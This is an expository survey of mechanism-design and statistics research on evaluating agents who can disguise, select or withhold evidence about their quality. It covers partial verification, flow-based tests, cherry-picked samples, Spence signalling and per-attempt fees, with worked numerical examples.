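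The argument relies on the third condition, that changes chain together. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives an example where they don't. A buyer wants crates of fresh or decent produce but not rotten produce, and judges them by appearance. The seller gains 20 from each crate the buyer accepts. With dyes and scents, she can make decent produce look fresh for 10 or rotten produce look decent for 10, but making rotten produce look fresh costs 30, more than the two smaller changes combined.

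If the buyer accepts every crate that doesn't look rotten, the seller will spend 10 on each rotten crate and get it accepted. The buyer should instead accept only crates that look fresh. The seller will then treat the decent crates but not the rotten ones, and the buyer will get exactly the crates he wants.

No truthful policy does as well. If the buyer accepts fresh-looking crates, he must also accept decent-looking ones, or the seller will disguise them as fresh. He must then accept rotten-looking ones for the same reason. The best policy works because the seller will pay to disguise a crate as one grade better than it is, but not two.

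Economists call a setting *partial verification* when each type can pass as some other types but not all of them. For instance, a customer in an online market can pretend to have arrived later than she did, but not earlier. Green and Laffont first characterized the cases in which the revelation principle holds. According to *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021), if all types want the same outcomes, the principle holds if and only if, whenever one type can pass as a second and the second can pass as a third, the first can also pass as the third.

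Kephart also describes a way to save the principle when they don't. The buyer could ask the seller how good a crate is, then demand the appearance that such a crate would have had under the best untruthful scheme. The seller of a decent crate would admit that it was decent, and the buyer would tell her to make it look fresh. This formally restores truth-telling, but the principal still has to work out what to demand from each type, which Kephart points out is the NP-hard part.

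For ordered signals, the 2019 paper states the revelation principle for every policy and every type at once, which is more than its proof shows. In the proof, the principal applies the reshaping that is best for one type, but the best reshaping can differ between types. Suppose a committee sees two ideas and accepts a candidate if both look applied or both look theoretical. A candidate whose first idea is mixed will present it as applied if she expects her next idea to be applied, and as theoretical if she expects it to be theoretical. No single truthful policy matches this policy's chance of acceptance for every possible type.

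The gap does not affect the results that follow, because they do not need the principle to hold this generally. Under a counting policy, every agent's best reshaping is to turn a sample into a counted signal whenever possible, and the principal can do that for all of them.

### Finding the best set with a flow network

Truth-telling also makes the computation easy. When signals are ordered, the capable type can do no better than to show its samples as they are, so only the impostor's best imitation has to be computed, which is a network flow problem.

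The network has one node for each kind of sample. A source supplies each node with the impostor's share of that kind, given by b. A pipe of unlimited capacity runs from one node to another whenever the first kind of sample can turn into the second. Another pipe runs from each node to a sink, and its capacity is the capable type's share of that kind, given by g. The maximum flow is the largest part of the capable type's record that the impostor can reproduce, and the directed distance is one minus that flow.

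By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow equals the smallest total capacity of pipes whose removal separates the source from the sink. The principal should count the kinds of sample whose nodes are on the sink's side of this minimum cut. (One passage in the 2019 paper gives the source's side, but the paper's proof gives the sink's.) Standard algorithms find the cut quickly, even in networks with far too many sets to try one by one.

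Suppose work comes in three grades and agents can only make it look worse than it is.

| Type | Strong | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Impostor | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Strong work makes up 0.3 of the impostor's work, and the pipe for that grade could carry 0.5. Middling and weak work make up the other 0.7, but their pipes can carry only 0.5 together, and the surplus cannot move up to the strong grade. The maximum flow is therefore 0.8 and the distance is 0.2. The minimum cut, also 0.8, goes through the supply of strong work (0.3) and the sink pipes for middling work (0.3) and weak work (0.2). Only the strong grade remains on the sink's side, so the principal should count strong work. By the two-type formula, 150 samples are enough.

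In the other direction the distance is 0, because the capable type can make its record look just like the impostor's by showing two-fifths of its strong work as middling. An evaluator who wants strong performers can therefore keep weaker ones out, but the organizer of a beginners' chess tournament cannot rely on results to keep out a strong player who loses on purpose.

### One record for many rivals

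When signals are ordered, a capable agent can send the same honest record whichever impostor the principal has in mind. The principal can therefore run all kℓ tests on the whole record and needs no phases. Theorem 5 gives the length as

T ≥ 2 ln(kℓ/δ)/ε².

This is the formula of Theorem 4 without the factor ℓ. With one capable type, ten impostors and a margin of 0.1, it requires 1,060 samples, compared with about 10,600 for the phased policy.

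The hiring example isn't ordered, because no venue shows that an idea is mixed. Adding a fourth venue that took only mixed ideas would make it ordered. Each kind of idea would then have its own venue, and the only alternatives would be less selective ones. The wanted researcher could publish half her ideas at the new venue, 40% at KDD and 10% at COLT. To exclude the theorist, the committee would require at least 75% of papers to be at the new venue or KDD, where he can place at most 60%. To exclude the less versatile researcher, it would require at least 55% to be at the new venue or COLT, where he can place at most 50%.

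A record of 738 papers would be enough for both checks, half as many as with equal phases but only 82 fewer than with well-sized phases. The larger benefit is that the researcher no longer needs a timetable. A good candidate who had never heard of the policy would pass by sending each idea where it naturally fits.

### One policy against every impostor

With ordered signals, the principal no longer needs a list of impostor types. The policy in Theorem 6 depends only on g and works against every impostor at a distance of at least ε. The principal uses the flow method to compute the directed distance from g to the record, and accepts the agent if this distance is below ε/2.

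In effect, the principal checks every set of samples that could be worth counting, meaning every set that includes, with each kind of sample, all the kinds that agents could turn into it. Suppose work comes in three grades and agents can only lower the grade. The principal would count strong work alone, or strong and middling work together, but never middling work alone. It rejects an agent if the agent's share of samples in any such set is at least ε/2 below the capable type's share.

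A capable agent must pass all these checks, and bad luck could make it fail any of them, so the number of sets affects how long the record must be. That number depends on the *width* of the order, written ρ, which is the largest number of kinds of sample such that none can turn into another. Three grades in a chain, for example, have width 1. By Dilworth's theorem, ρ chains are enough to cover every kind of sample. In each chain, a set worth counting contains the top few kinds and none of those below, so the number of kinds it contains from each chain determines the set. Multiplying the numbers of options for all the chains gives at most (1 + |S|/ρ)^ρ sets, where |S| is the number of kinds of sample.

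For any one set, the probability that a capable agent falls short by ε/2 is at most exp(−Tε²/2). Adding these probabilities over all the sets and requiring a total of at most δ gives

T ≥ 2(ρ ln(1 + |S|/ρ) + ln(1/δ))/ε².

An impostor at distance ε has at least one set in which he cannot match a capable agent, however he adapts. The principal can catch him with that one check, so the impostor's side of the calculation needs only the two-type formula.

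The 2019 paper prints the two terms in the bracket, a and b, as a product, although its argument leads to a sum. If both terms are greater than 1, the printed formula is safe whenever (a − 1)(b − 1) ≥ 1, because the product is then at least as large as the sum. With errors of 5%, it is safe for all but the smallest orders, which are chains of up to three grades and pairs of unrelated kinds. The table compares the two versions at a margin of 0.1.

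| What agents can do | Kinds of sample | Width | Samples (sum) | Samples (product, as printed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade work through 3 grades | 3 | 1 | 877 | 831 |
| Choose less selective venues, with a venue for mixed ideas | 4 | 2 | 1,039 | 1,317 |
| Degrade work through 101 grades | 101 | 1 | 1,525 | 2,772 |
| Hide any of 100 kinds of result | 101 | 100 | 14,562 | 41,829 |

The two-type formula requires 600 samples in every row against one known impostor at the same margin. Doing without a list of impostors therefore takes few extra samples when the order is narrow and many when it is wide. The order is very wide when agents can only show or hide results, because they cannot turn one visible result into another. The theorem proves that such long records are enough, but not that they are necessary.

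For wide orders, Theorem 7 gives a shorter record if the impostor uses the same strategy in every round. His signals are then independent draws from one distribution that differs from g by at least ε. The principal can use a standard test of whether data come from a known distribution, and the number of samples needed grows with √|S|/ε². For 101 kinds of sample, √|S| is about 10, while the corresponding term in Theorem 6 is about 70 when agents can only hide results. These figures can't be converted directly into record lengths because the constant in Theorem 7 is unspecified.

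The shorter test's guarantee does not cover an impostor who adjusts to his record so far, as anyone who keeps a CV is likely to do. The test also checks for any difference from g, so it can reject a record that is too good. An agent with more strong work than the capable type would pass comfortably under the policy of Theorem 6, but she might have to spoil some of that work to pass under the policy of Theorem 7.

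### Outcomes between acceptance and rejection

The 2021 paper on automated mechanism design works out how a principal should use intermediate outcomes. Each agent reports a type once, and the principal chooses one of several outcomes for that agent, such as rejection, a place on a waiting list, or admission with a scholarship. All agents rank the outcomes the same way. The principal knows which types can pass as which others, and assigns a loss to each combination of type and outcome.

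The 2019 results can be used to list which types can pass as which others. In the long run, type A can pass as type B if the directed distance from B to A is zero. By the triangle inequality, if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C, so the revelation principle holds for any list compiled this way. By Theorem 2, compiling the list may be hard unless the signals are ordered.

Under a truthful policy, an agent who can pass as another type must receive at least as good an outcome as that type. Suppose a university wants to hire the applied researcher but not the researcher with only mixed ideas. The researcher with only mixed ideas can copy any record the applied researcher produces. The two types are equally common among applicants, and the university's costs are as follows.

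| Type | Rejection | Fixed-term post | Permanent post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted applied researcher | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Researcher with only mixed ideas | 0 | 2 | 9 |

The university would like to give her a permanent post and reject him, but he would imitate her. Its loss is 10 if it rejects both, 9 if it gives both permanent posts, and 5 if it gives both fixed-term posts. Every policy that treats him better than her leads to a loss of at least 12.

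With many types and outcomes, the principal can find the truthful policy with the lowest loss by computing another minimum cut. The network has a row of nodes for each type, running from the worst outcome to the best. Where the cut crosses a row determines that type's outcome, and the capacity at that point is the principal's loss from that outcome. Links of unlimited capacity between the rows rule out any cut that would give an agent a worse outcome than a type it can imitate. The MINCUT classifier, which researchers have tried on credit records, uses a simplified version for two outcomes.

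A lottery can sometimes beat every fixed assignment. In an extreme example from the paper, two types can imitate each other, and the principal must give the middle of three outcomes to one type and never to the other. No fixed assignment achieves this, but the principal can offer the second type an even chance of the best or the worst outcome, which the agent values as much as the middle one. Lotteries don't help when the principal's costs are convex in the agents' utility, as they are in the hiring table if candidates value the three outcomes at equal intervals. Zhang and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine colleges making their admissions explicitly random.

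The cut method finds the best truthful policy, which may not be the best policy overall. The buyer of produce, for instance, would do better with a policy that relies on disguise. When imitations do not chain together, finding the best policy of any kind is NP-hard, even with only two outcomes and agents who all want the same one. If agents rank the outcomes differently, finding the best truthful policy without lotteries is also NP-hard, even with only three outcomes and when the revelation principle holds.

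## Theory on agents who choose which results to show

An agent who cannot alter any result can still mislead the principal by choosing which results to show. For example, a department chair with time to read three of a candidate's papers may ask a colleague who supports the candidate to pick them. In *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*, Zhang and colleagues study an agent who has T genuine samples and shows m of them. They assume both numbers are known. As before, the principal commits to a policy first.

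### One paper out of fifty

Suppose a candidate has 50 papers and chooses one for the chair to read, and the chair can tell only whether that paper is good. The natural policy is to accept the candidate if the paper is good. The candidate then needs just one good paper. If each paper is independently good with probability p, the chance of acceptance is 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

| What the chair accepts | Capable type: expected number in 50 | Impostor: expected number in 50 | Capable type accepted | Impostor accepted |
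|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good paper, where 5% of the capable type's papers and 0.5% of the impostor's are good | 2.5 | 0.25 | 92% | 22% |
| A good paper, where the shares are 95% and 5% | 47.5 | 2.5 | almost 100% | 92% |
| The same, but the paper must also have an irrelevant feature found in 1 paper in 20 | 2.4 | 0.13 | 91% | 12% |

(Zhang and colleagues print 92% for the capable type in the last row, but their formula gives 91%.)

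In the first row, selection helps the chair. A paper picked at random would tell her almost nothing, because it would be good only 5% of the time for a capable candidate and 0.5% of the time for an impostor. The agent searches all 50 papers for her, and usually finds a good one if the candidate is capable.

In the second row, selection ruins a test that would otherwise work well. A randomly chosen paper would be good 95% of the time for the capable type and 5% of the time for the impostor. But an impostor with 50 papers has two or three good ones on average, and will show one of those.

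### A requirement that has nothing to do with quality

Zhang and colleagues propose the remedy in the third row. The chair could demand a good paper whose 42nd letter is a vowel, or a scout could demand a clip in which the player scores a three-pointer while a girl eats popcorn in the background. Even a mediocre player has a three-pointer on film, but only a player who scores them often is likely to have such a clip.

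A feature found in 1 paper in 20 divides both types' supply of acceptable papers by 20. The capable type still expects to have more than two, while the impostor expects an eighth of one. The requirement works by making the impostor's supply run out first, so its strictness matters:

| Share of papers with the feature | Capable type accepted | Impostor accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All (no requirement) | almost 100% | 92% |
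| 1 in 2 | almost 100% | 72% |
| 1 in 5 | almost 100% | 40% |
| 1 in 20 | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 38% | 2% |

The device works only if the feature is unrelated to quality and agents cannot add it. Anyone can easily change the 42nd letter of a draft, so the chair would have to restrict the rule to published versions. She must also choose the feature after the papers exist, or candidates will write to fit it. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing it close to the decision. She also needs a good idea of T to decide how strict the rule should be.

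Even when all this holds, the rule rejects 9% of capable candidates for a reason unrelated to their work, which would be awkward to explain to them. If the chair has a complete numbered list of a candidate's papers, she can do better by naming one at random. She would then accept 95% of capable candidates and 5% of impostors.

### Ranking samples by likelihood ratio

When the agent shows one sample, a policy is a set of acceptable samples. A type's chance of acceptance depends only on how often it produces a sample in that set. The principal therefore wants a set that the capable type hits often and the impostor rarely.

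The *likelihood ratio* of a sample is the capable type's probability of producing it divided by the impostor's. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the best policies for m = 1 accept every sample whose ratio exceeds some threshold. Suppose a policy accepted some samples with a ratio of 2 and refused others with a ratio of 3. The principal could refuse some of the first group and accept some of the second, keeping the capable type's chance of acceptance the same. The impostor's chance would fall, because it is less likely to produce the newly accepted samples than the newly refused ones.

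The swap works only if the principal can divide the samples finely. If the samples come in a few indivisible kinds, choosing which kinds to accept is a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items within a weight limit. A kind's value is how often the capable type produces it, and its weight is how often the impostor does. Deciding whether a deterministic policy can meet given targets for both types is then NP-hard, even when the agent has only one sample. Irrelevant features remove this difficulty because they let the principal split a kind, for example by accepting only the half of its samples that have a certain feature.

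When the agent must show every sample (m = T), the best policy is again a threshold. The principal multiplies the ratios of all the samples and accepts if the product is high enough.

The same rule fails for the cases in between. In the counterexample, the agent has three results and shows two. The capable type produces a 2 with probability 0.9 and a 1 with probability 0.1, and never produces a 0. The impostor produces a 0 with probability 0.8, and a 1 or a 2 with probability 0.1 each. The likelihood ratio is 81 for the pair {2,2}, 9 for {1,2} and 1 for {1,1}.

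| Pairs the principal accepts | Capable type accepted | Impostor accepted |
|---|---|---|
| {2,2} | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| {2,2} and {1,2} | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| {2,2}, {1,2} and {1,1} | 100% | 10.4% |
| {2,2} and {1,1} | 100% | 5.6% |

The first three policies follow the ratio. The last does not, but it accepts every capable agent and only about half as many impostors as the third. A capable agent's three results are all 1s or 2s, so at least two of them must match. An agent who can show only a mismatched pair must therefore be hiding a 0, and only impostors have 0s. The pair {1,2} looks better than {1,1} on its own, but it reveals more about the result the agent left out.

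The example also shows that the principal cannot always rank results on a single scale and ask for the best two. An agent with the results 1, 2 and 2 should show the two 2s, while an agent with 1, 1 and 2 should show the two 1s. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the best policies for these intermediate cases have any natural structure and whether they can be computed efficiently.

### What the largest ratio determines

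If the agent has a very large supply of samples, the principal can afford to accept only the most telling kind. Let r be the largest likelihood ratio of any sample. The principal accepts a small set of samples with ratios near r, small enough that the capable type expects only a few of them, say λ, among all its samples. The impostor then expects λ/r. The capable type has none with probability e^(−λ), and the impostor has none with probability e^(−λ/r), so the first probability is the second raised to the power r. Writing p_g and p_b for the two types' chances of acceptance, the best possible trade-off for m = 1 is

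p_g + (1 − p_b)^r = 1.

The principal picks a point on this curve by choosing λ. An irrelevant requirement leaves every ratio unchanged, so it moves the principal along the curve but cannot improve the curve. In the example with shares of 95% and 5%, r is 19, and the chair can at best hold both errors to about 11%.

Suppose 1% of the capable type's results are landmark discoveries, compared with 0.01% of the impostor's. The total variation distance is just under 0.01, so one randomly drawn result barely helps the principal tell the types apart. But r is 100, and if each type has 340 results and shows its best, the principal can hold both errors to about 3%. The pair with shares of 95% and 5% has a distance of 0.9, so it is easier to separate with honest samples but harder to separate when agents choose which results to show.

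Showing more results reduces the errors further. Theorem 3 covers an agent who shows m samples out of a very large supply. The principal accepts a set of samples so small that the capable type expects m√r of them and the impostor m/√r, and requires all m shown samples to come from that set. One type then usually has more than enough and the other too few. Each error is at most

exp(−½(1 − r^(−1/2))² m).

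| Largest likelihood ratio r | Error of each kind with one sample shown | Samples shown that guarantee errors below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43% | 178 |
| 2 | 38% | 70 |
| 10 | 16% | 13 |
| 19 | 11% | 11 |
| 100 | 3% | 8 |

The last column overestimates the number of samples needed. At a ratio of 100, one sample is enough, and at a ratio of 2, an exact calculation gives 23 instead of 70. The formula also assumes that the principal knows T, since the size of the acceptable set depends on T.

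### Several kinds of impostor

Suppose a university wants to hire a researcher whose papers are half theoretical and half applied, and to avoid two specialists, one whose papers are 99% theoretical and one whose papers are 99% applied. If the committee reads only one paper, no policy favors the capable candidate over both specialists. Whichever kinds of paper the committee accepts, her share of acceptable papers is the average of the specialists' shares, so at least one specialist's share is at least as large as hers.

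If each candidate has ten papers and shows two, the committee can ask for one of each kind. The capable candidate fails only if all ten of her papers are the same kind, and she passes with probability 0.998. Each specialist passes less than 10% of the time. If the committee asked for two papers of the same kind instead, one of the specialists would pass almost every time. The committee has to judge the papers together, which it can't do by scoring each one separately.

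Theorem 4 covers the case where one paper is shown, there are several impostors and one capable type, and the committee wants to maximize its expected benefit, given how common each type is and how harmful each error is. For large T, the committee should accept only one kind of paper. An impostor's chance of acceptance rises steeply with its first few acceptable papers and then levels off, so letting one impostor have many acceptable papers does less harm than letting several impostors have a few each. The result fails when two capable types produce different kinds of paper, because the committee must then accept both kinds.

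If the committee prefers to set a target for each type, it can quickly check whether a policy meets them all, provided each agent shows one paper and papers fall into a known list of kinds. A target such as "accept this type at least 90% of the time" is equivalent to requiring a minimum share of acceptable papers. This is a linear condition, and standard software can solve many of these together.

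Choosing which papers to show can become hard for the agent as the number shown grows. Suppose each paper rules out some impostors, because they would never have written it, and the committee accepts a candidate only if the papers shown rule out every impostor. Finding m papers that do this is the Set Cover problem, which also made it hard for a principal to choose which venues to count. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 papers out of 50, but about ten billion ways to choose 10. In the hardest cases, a capable candidate might never find a selection that the committee would accept, even if one exists.

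### When the best of many draws tells more than a random one

The examples with good papers show that selection can help or hurt. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) gives an exact condition for when it does each, for results on a continuous scale. Each result is the agent's quality plus random noise, and the evaluator sees either one random result or the highest of several. She knows which of these she is seeing and adjusts her cut-off accordingly.

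Everyone's best result is higher than their typical result, and the evaluator can allow for that. How easily the evaluator can see a difference in quality depends on whether best results are more or less scattered than ordinary ones. If they are less scattered, the difference is clearer.

Whether selection helps or hurts the evaluator depends on how the noise compares with the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to describe the maximum of many draws. With Gumbel noise, taking the best of T results raises the score by log T on average and leaves the scatter the same, so the evaluator can subtract log T and learn as much as she would from a single result. Selection helps if the noise thins out faster than the Gumbel at the top and more slowly at the bottom, and hurts if the reverse holds. Formally, if F(x) is the probability that the noise is at most x, more draws always help when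 log(−log F) is concave and always hurt when it is convex.

Normal noise is on the helpful side and exponential noise on the harmful side. The table compares two types whose qualities differ by 1, under normal and exponential noise that each have a standard deviation of 1. The cut-off is set so that the two errors are equal.

| Noise | Error from one random result | Error from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
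| Normal | 31% | 19% |
| Gumbel | 33% | 33% |
| Exponential | 27% | 33% |

Exponential noise can only raise a result above the agent's true quality, so any result below the capable type's quality must come from an impostor. This makes low results the most informative. A random result from the impostor falls below that level 63% of the time, but the best of ten does so only 1% of the time, because selection hides the low results that would expose him.

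The largest likelihood ratio limits how reliably the evaluator can separate the types. With exponential noise, a score is at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the capable type as under the impostor, however high the score is. Putting r = e into the trade-off for one shown sample gives errors of 33%, and no irrelevant requirement can do better when the supply is large. With normal noise, the ratio grows without limit as the score rises, so the best of enough draws can separate the types as reliably as the evaluator likes.

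Di Tillio and colleagues prove a similar theorem for an evaluator who sees several of the highest results. It requires a somewhat stronger condition, and the conclusions for normal and exponential noise are the same as before. The published version, *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021), also applies the theory to auctions and finds realistic conditions under which the winning bids reveal less as the number of bidders grows.

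An evaluator who does not realize that the agent selected the results will accept too often. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that this can still leave her better off if she was strongly inclined to reject at first, because the benefit of accepting more of the capable agents may outweigh the harm of accepting more impostors.

### When the principal does not know how many results there are

Most of these policies depend on knowing T. In the example with the 1-in-20 requirement, an impostor with 500 papers instead of 50 would pass 71% of the time, more often than a capable candidate with only 20 papers, who would pass 62% of the time.

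Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, isolates the evaluator's uncertainty about how much data the agent has. The evaluator can read everything the agent sends, and samples are so plentiful that chance has no effect. The evaluator estimates quality rather than accepting or rejecting, and the agent wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

In one of Gao's examples, a developer wants to prove that a rain-forecasting algorithm is good. The frequencies below are Gao's, and the counts come from applying them to records of 200 and 300 forecasts.

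| Outcome | Good algorithm | Poor algorithm | 200 forecasts, good | 300 forecasts, poor | Poor record after deleting 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly forecast no rain | 0.6 | 0.4 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Correctly forecast rain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Forecast rain, none fell | 0.1 | 0.3 | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| Forecast no rain, rain fell | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

After the developer of the poor algorithm deletes 100 forecasts, including some correct ones, the remaining record is identical to the good algorithm's. Nothing in that record shows that forecasts are missing, so an evaluator can suspect deletion only if she has some idea of how many forecasts the developer should have.

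The developer of the poor algorithm needs one and a half times as much data because the largest likelihood ratio, for correct forecasts of no rain, is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Gao proves that the frequencies affect the outcome only through these largest ratios, one for each pair of quality levels. If the evaluator knew that nobody could have more than 300 forecasts, a record of more than 200 with the good algorithm's frequencies would prove that the algorithm was good, but shorter records would remain ambiguous. Uncertainty about how much data each agent has therefore benefits impostors with a lot of data at the expense of capable agents with little, who show everything they have and are still doubted.

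The ambiguity shrinks as the evaluator becomes more certain how much data the agent has, and it disappears when she knows the exact amount. She can then treat any missing result as a bad one, which forces the agent to show everything. Not knowing how much the agent has is therefore a separate problem from the principal's limit on how much she can read. In Gao's setting, a reliable count of attempts completely solves the problem of not knowing, but the chair who reads one paper out of 50 is still limited in what she can read, even though she knows the count.

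Gao also finds that evaluators are never worse off for requiring agents to record outcomes in more detail, because splitting a category can raise the largest likelihood ratio but cannot lower it. For example, if good and poor algorithms differ mainly in how they forecast dry days in winter, recording the season would make the good algorithm harder to imitate.

The uncertainty may hurt the agent too. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), a sender publicly commits to one experiment and can then run others in private and show only some of the outcomes. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender would be tempted to run them after its ideal experiment, then in every equilibrium the sender does worse than if it could rule them out.

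### Agents who would gain by not choosing

In the models above, the agent wants to be accepted whatever the truth. Many advisers care about the truth but are also biased in one direction. A politician, for example, may want investors to be well informed but slightly too optimistic. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) analyses a sender of this kind who has many genuine observations and can pass on only one. The receiver knows the direction of the sender's bias and corrects for it, so the sender cannot shift the receiver's view on average. But the sender still picks an extreme observation, because the receiver expects one and would over-correct a typical one. The receiver's loss comes from how much these extreme observations vary.

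Whether a receiver should prefer a biased expert to a less informed friend also depends on the noise. With normal noise, extreme observations become more tightly bunched as the number of observations grows, so an expert with enough of them is the better source however strongly he leans. With Laplace noise, whose tails are exponential, the extremes don't become more tightly bunched. The receiver's expected squared error is then about 1.6 if she listens to an expert with a very large number of observations and a strong leaning. If she listens to a friend who shares her leanings and shows the observation closest to the truth, it is 2/n², where n is the friend's number of observations. She should therefore prefer the friend even if he has only two observations, which give an error of 0.5.

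Haghtalab and colleagues show that if the sender could commit in advance to a rule for choosing which observation to pass on, he would choose the rule that minimizes the receiver's error, whatever his own leaning. When he has many observations and the noise is of a common kind, that rule is to pass on the most representative one.

Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, find a similar problem with proposals instead of evidence. In their main example, a proposer sees eight feasible policies and puts one forward, and the responder can assess it only a quarter of the time. About 84% of the proposals would benefit both sides, but the responder accepts only 34%, because she fears that the proposer has picked a policy that benefits only him. If the policy were picked at random, she would accept it without assessing it, and the average payoff would rise from 0.58 to 0.90 for the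 proposer and from 0.10 to 1.03 for the responder. The proposer cannot get this result just by promising to pick at random, because if the responder believed him, he would have every reason to propose his favourite instead.

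## Theory on charging for attempts and publishing the policy

In models of selective disclosure, attempts are free, so an impostor with 50 papers can usually find a good one to show. If each attempt has a cost, he has to weigh the value of acceptance against the cost of the attempts he is likely to need. A capable agent needs fewer attempts, so a suitable cost can deter him without deterring her. But she can only work out whether applying is worthwhile if she knows what the principal will accept. This raises the questions of whether the principal should commit to a policy in advance and whether it should publish that policy.

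### Signals that cost the capable less

Spence worked out the basic condition with an example about education. Workers in one group each produce 1, workers in another each produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Education does not affect what anyone produces.

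Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Workers then buy either exactly y* or nothing. Reaching y* raises the wage by 1, so the less productive buy nothing if y* is more than 1, and the more productive buy y* if y*/2 is less than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly. If units cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

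Spence's employer never commits to a requirement. An employer who believes that 1.5 units of education indicate a productive worker will set wages on that basis, and the workers' choices will confirm the belief. The same is true of 1.9 units, so a needlessly high requirement can persist. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 increases a productive worker's cost from 0.55 to 0.95 and gives the employer no extra information.

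Even the low requirement can leave every worker worse off. If the groups are equally large and nobody buys education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With a requirement of 1.1, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive keep 1.45 after paying for their education.

### Paying for each attempt

Many tests charge everyone the same fee. *Classification with Few Tests through Self-Selection* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) shows that a uniform fee can separate the types because the capable type needs fewer attempts, even though such a fee seems to rule out Spence's condition.

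In the model, acceptance is worth 1 to every agent and each test costs c. The results of an agent's tests are independent draws from his distribution. He can stop or take another test at any time, much as American college applicants can retake the SAT, and he need not submit his bad results. The principal announces in advance which results, or combinations of results, are enough for acceptance.

Under these rules, an agent either never takes a test or continues until the principal accepts him. Suppose an agent found it worthwhile to start and has just failed a test. He cannot recover the fee, and the principal will not hold the failure against him. His prospects are at least as good as they were at the start, so it is still worthwhile to continue. Since everyone who starts is eventually accepted, the principal can keep an impostor out only by making sure he never starts.

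An agent starts if he expects to pay less in total than acceptance is worth. (Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent who would just break even stays away.) The principal therefore makes no errors if

c · E[tests the capable type needs] < 1 ≤ c · E[tests the impostor needs].

Suppose an agent needs only one pass to earn something worth 1, and the capable type passes each test 60% of the time and the impostor 50%. The capable type needs 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 tests on average and the impostor needs 2, so any fee per test from 0.5 up to but not including 0.6 works. At a fee of 0.55, the capable type expects to pay 0.92 in total, while the impostor would expect to pay 1.10.

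The margin between these types is only 0.1. If the principal required everyone to take the test, it would need up to 600 results per agent to keep both errors below 5%. With the fee, it makes no errors, and capable agents take fewer than two tests on average. The extra information comes from the agents, who know their own pass rates and reveal them by applying or staying away. Zhang and colleagues prove that a suitable fee and policy exist whenever the two types' results differ, however slightly.

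The same calculation applies to the chair who reads one paper out of 50. She accepted 92% of impostors when 95% of capable candidates' papers and 5% of impostors' papers were good. But an impostor needs to write 20 papers on average to produce a good one, so he won't start if each paper costs him at least 5% of the job's value. A capable candidate needs only 1.05 on average and will start at any cost below 95% of the job's value. Any cost between these two limits deters only impostors, so the chair needs only a rough idea of what a paper costs.

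### Fewer tests or lower fees

When the principal sets the fee, it can design the policy so that nobody needs more than two tests. It accepts an agent who passes the first test, and also anyone who takes a second, whatever the result. The principal learns nothing from the second test. Its purpose is to charge the agent a second fee, which impostors pay more often.

| Policy | Capable type's expected tests | Impostor's expected tests | Fees that work | Capable type's expected total at the lowest fee |
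|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one test | 1.67 | 2 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Pass the first test or take two | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.667 to 0.714 | 0.93 |

No other perfectly accurate policy gives capable agents a better chance of finishing within any given number of tests. But capable agents pay more to finish sooner, and the range of workable fees is less than half as wide.

A harder test with a lower fee reduces what a capable agent pays. If a single result is enough for acceptance and the fee deters impostors, a capable agent's expected total payment is at least 1/r of what acceptance is worth, where r is the largest likelihood ratio of any result. For the pass rates of 60% and 50%, r is 1.2 and the minimum is 0.83. For the landmark discoveries in the earlier example (1% of the capable type's results against 0.01% of the impostor's), r is 100. A principal could demand one such discovery and charge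 0.0001 of the value of acceptance per project. The impostor would need 10,000 projects on average and would not start. The capable agent would need 100 on average and would pay 1% of the value of acceptance, though 100 projects may be more than a career allows.

### When the principal cannot set the price

Often the main cost of an attempt is something the principal doesn't control, such as travel or the time it takes to write a paper. Suppose each attempt costs 0.1. If one pass were enough, the impostor would expect a total cost of 0.2 and would apply. To deter it, the principal has to make success rarer, which it can do by adding an irrelevant requirement that one pass in five happens to meet. The capable type then succeeds in 12% of attempts and the impostor in 10%. The capable type needs 8.3 attempts on average, for a total cost of 0.83, while the impostor needs 10, for a total cost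 of 1, so only the capable type applies.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using a paper's hash value, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But an author could keep making small edits, such as changing a comma, until the hash was favorable.

If the principal cannot subdivide results in this way, a fixed cost may rule out perfect accuracy. In one example, each test costs 0.9 and has two possible results. The capable type gets each half the time, and the impostor always gets the second. A capable agent will pay 0.9 only if her chance of succeeding at the first attempt is above 8/9, so the principal would have to accept both results, and the impostor would then also be certain to succeed at the first attempt.

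When results vary continuously, for any fixed cost per test c between 0 and 1, there is a perfectly accurate policy under which capable agents need at most ⌊1/c⌋ + 1 tests, where ⌊1/c⌋ is 1/c rounded down. The maximum is 4 tests at a cost of 0.3 and 11 at a cost of 0.1. If both types can produce the same results, no perfectly accurate policy can guarantee a lower maximum. An impostor who was sure to finish within ⌊1/c⌋ tests would never pay more than acceptance is worth, so the cost would not deter him.

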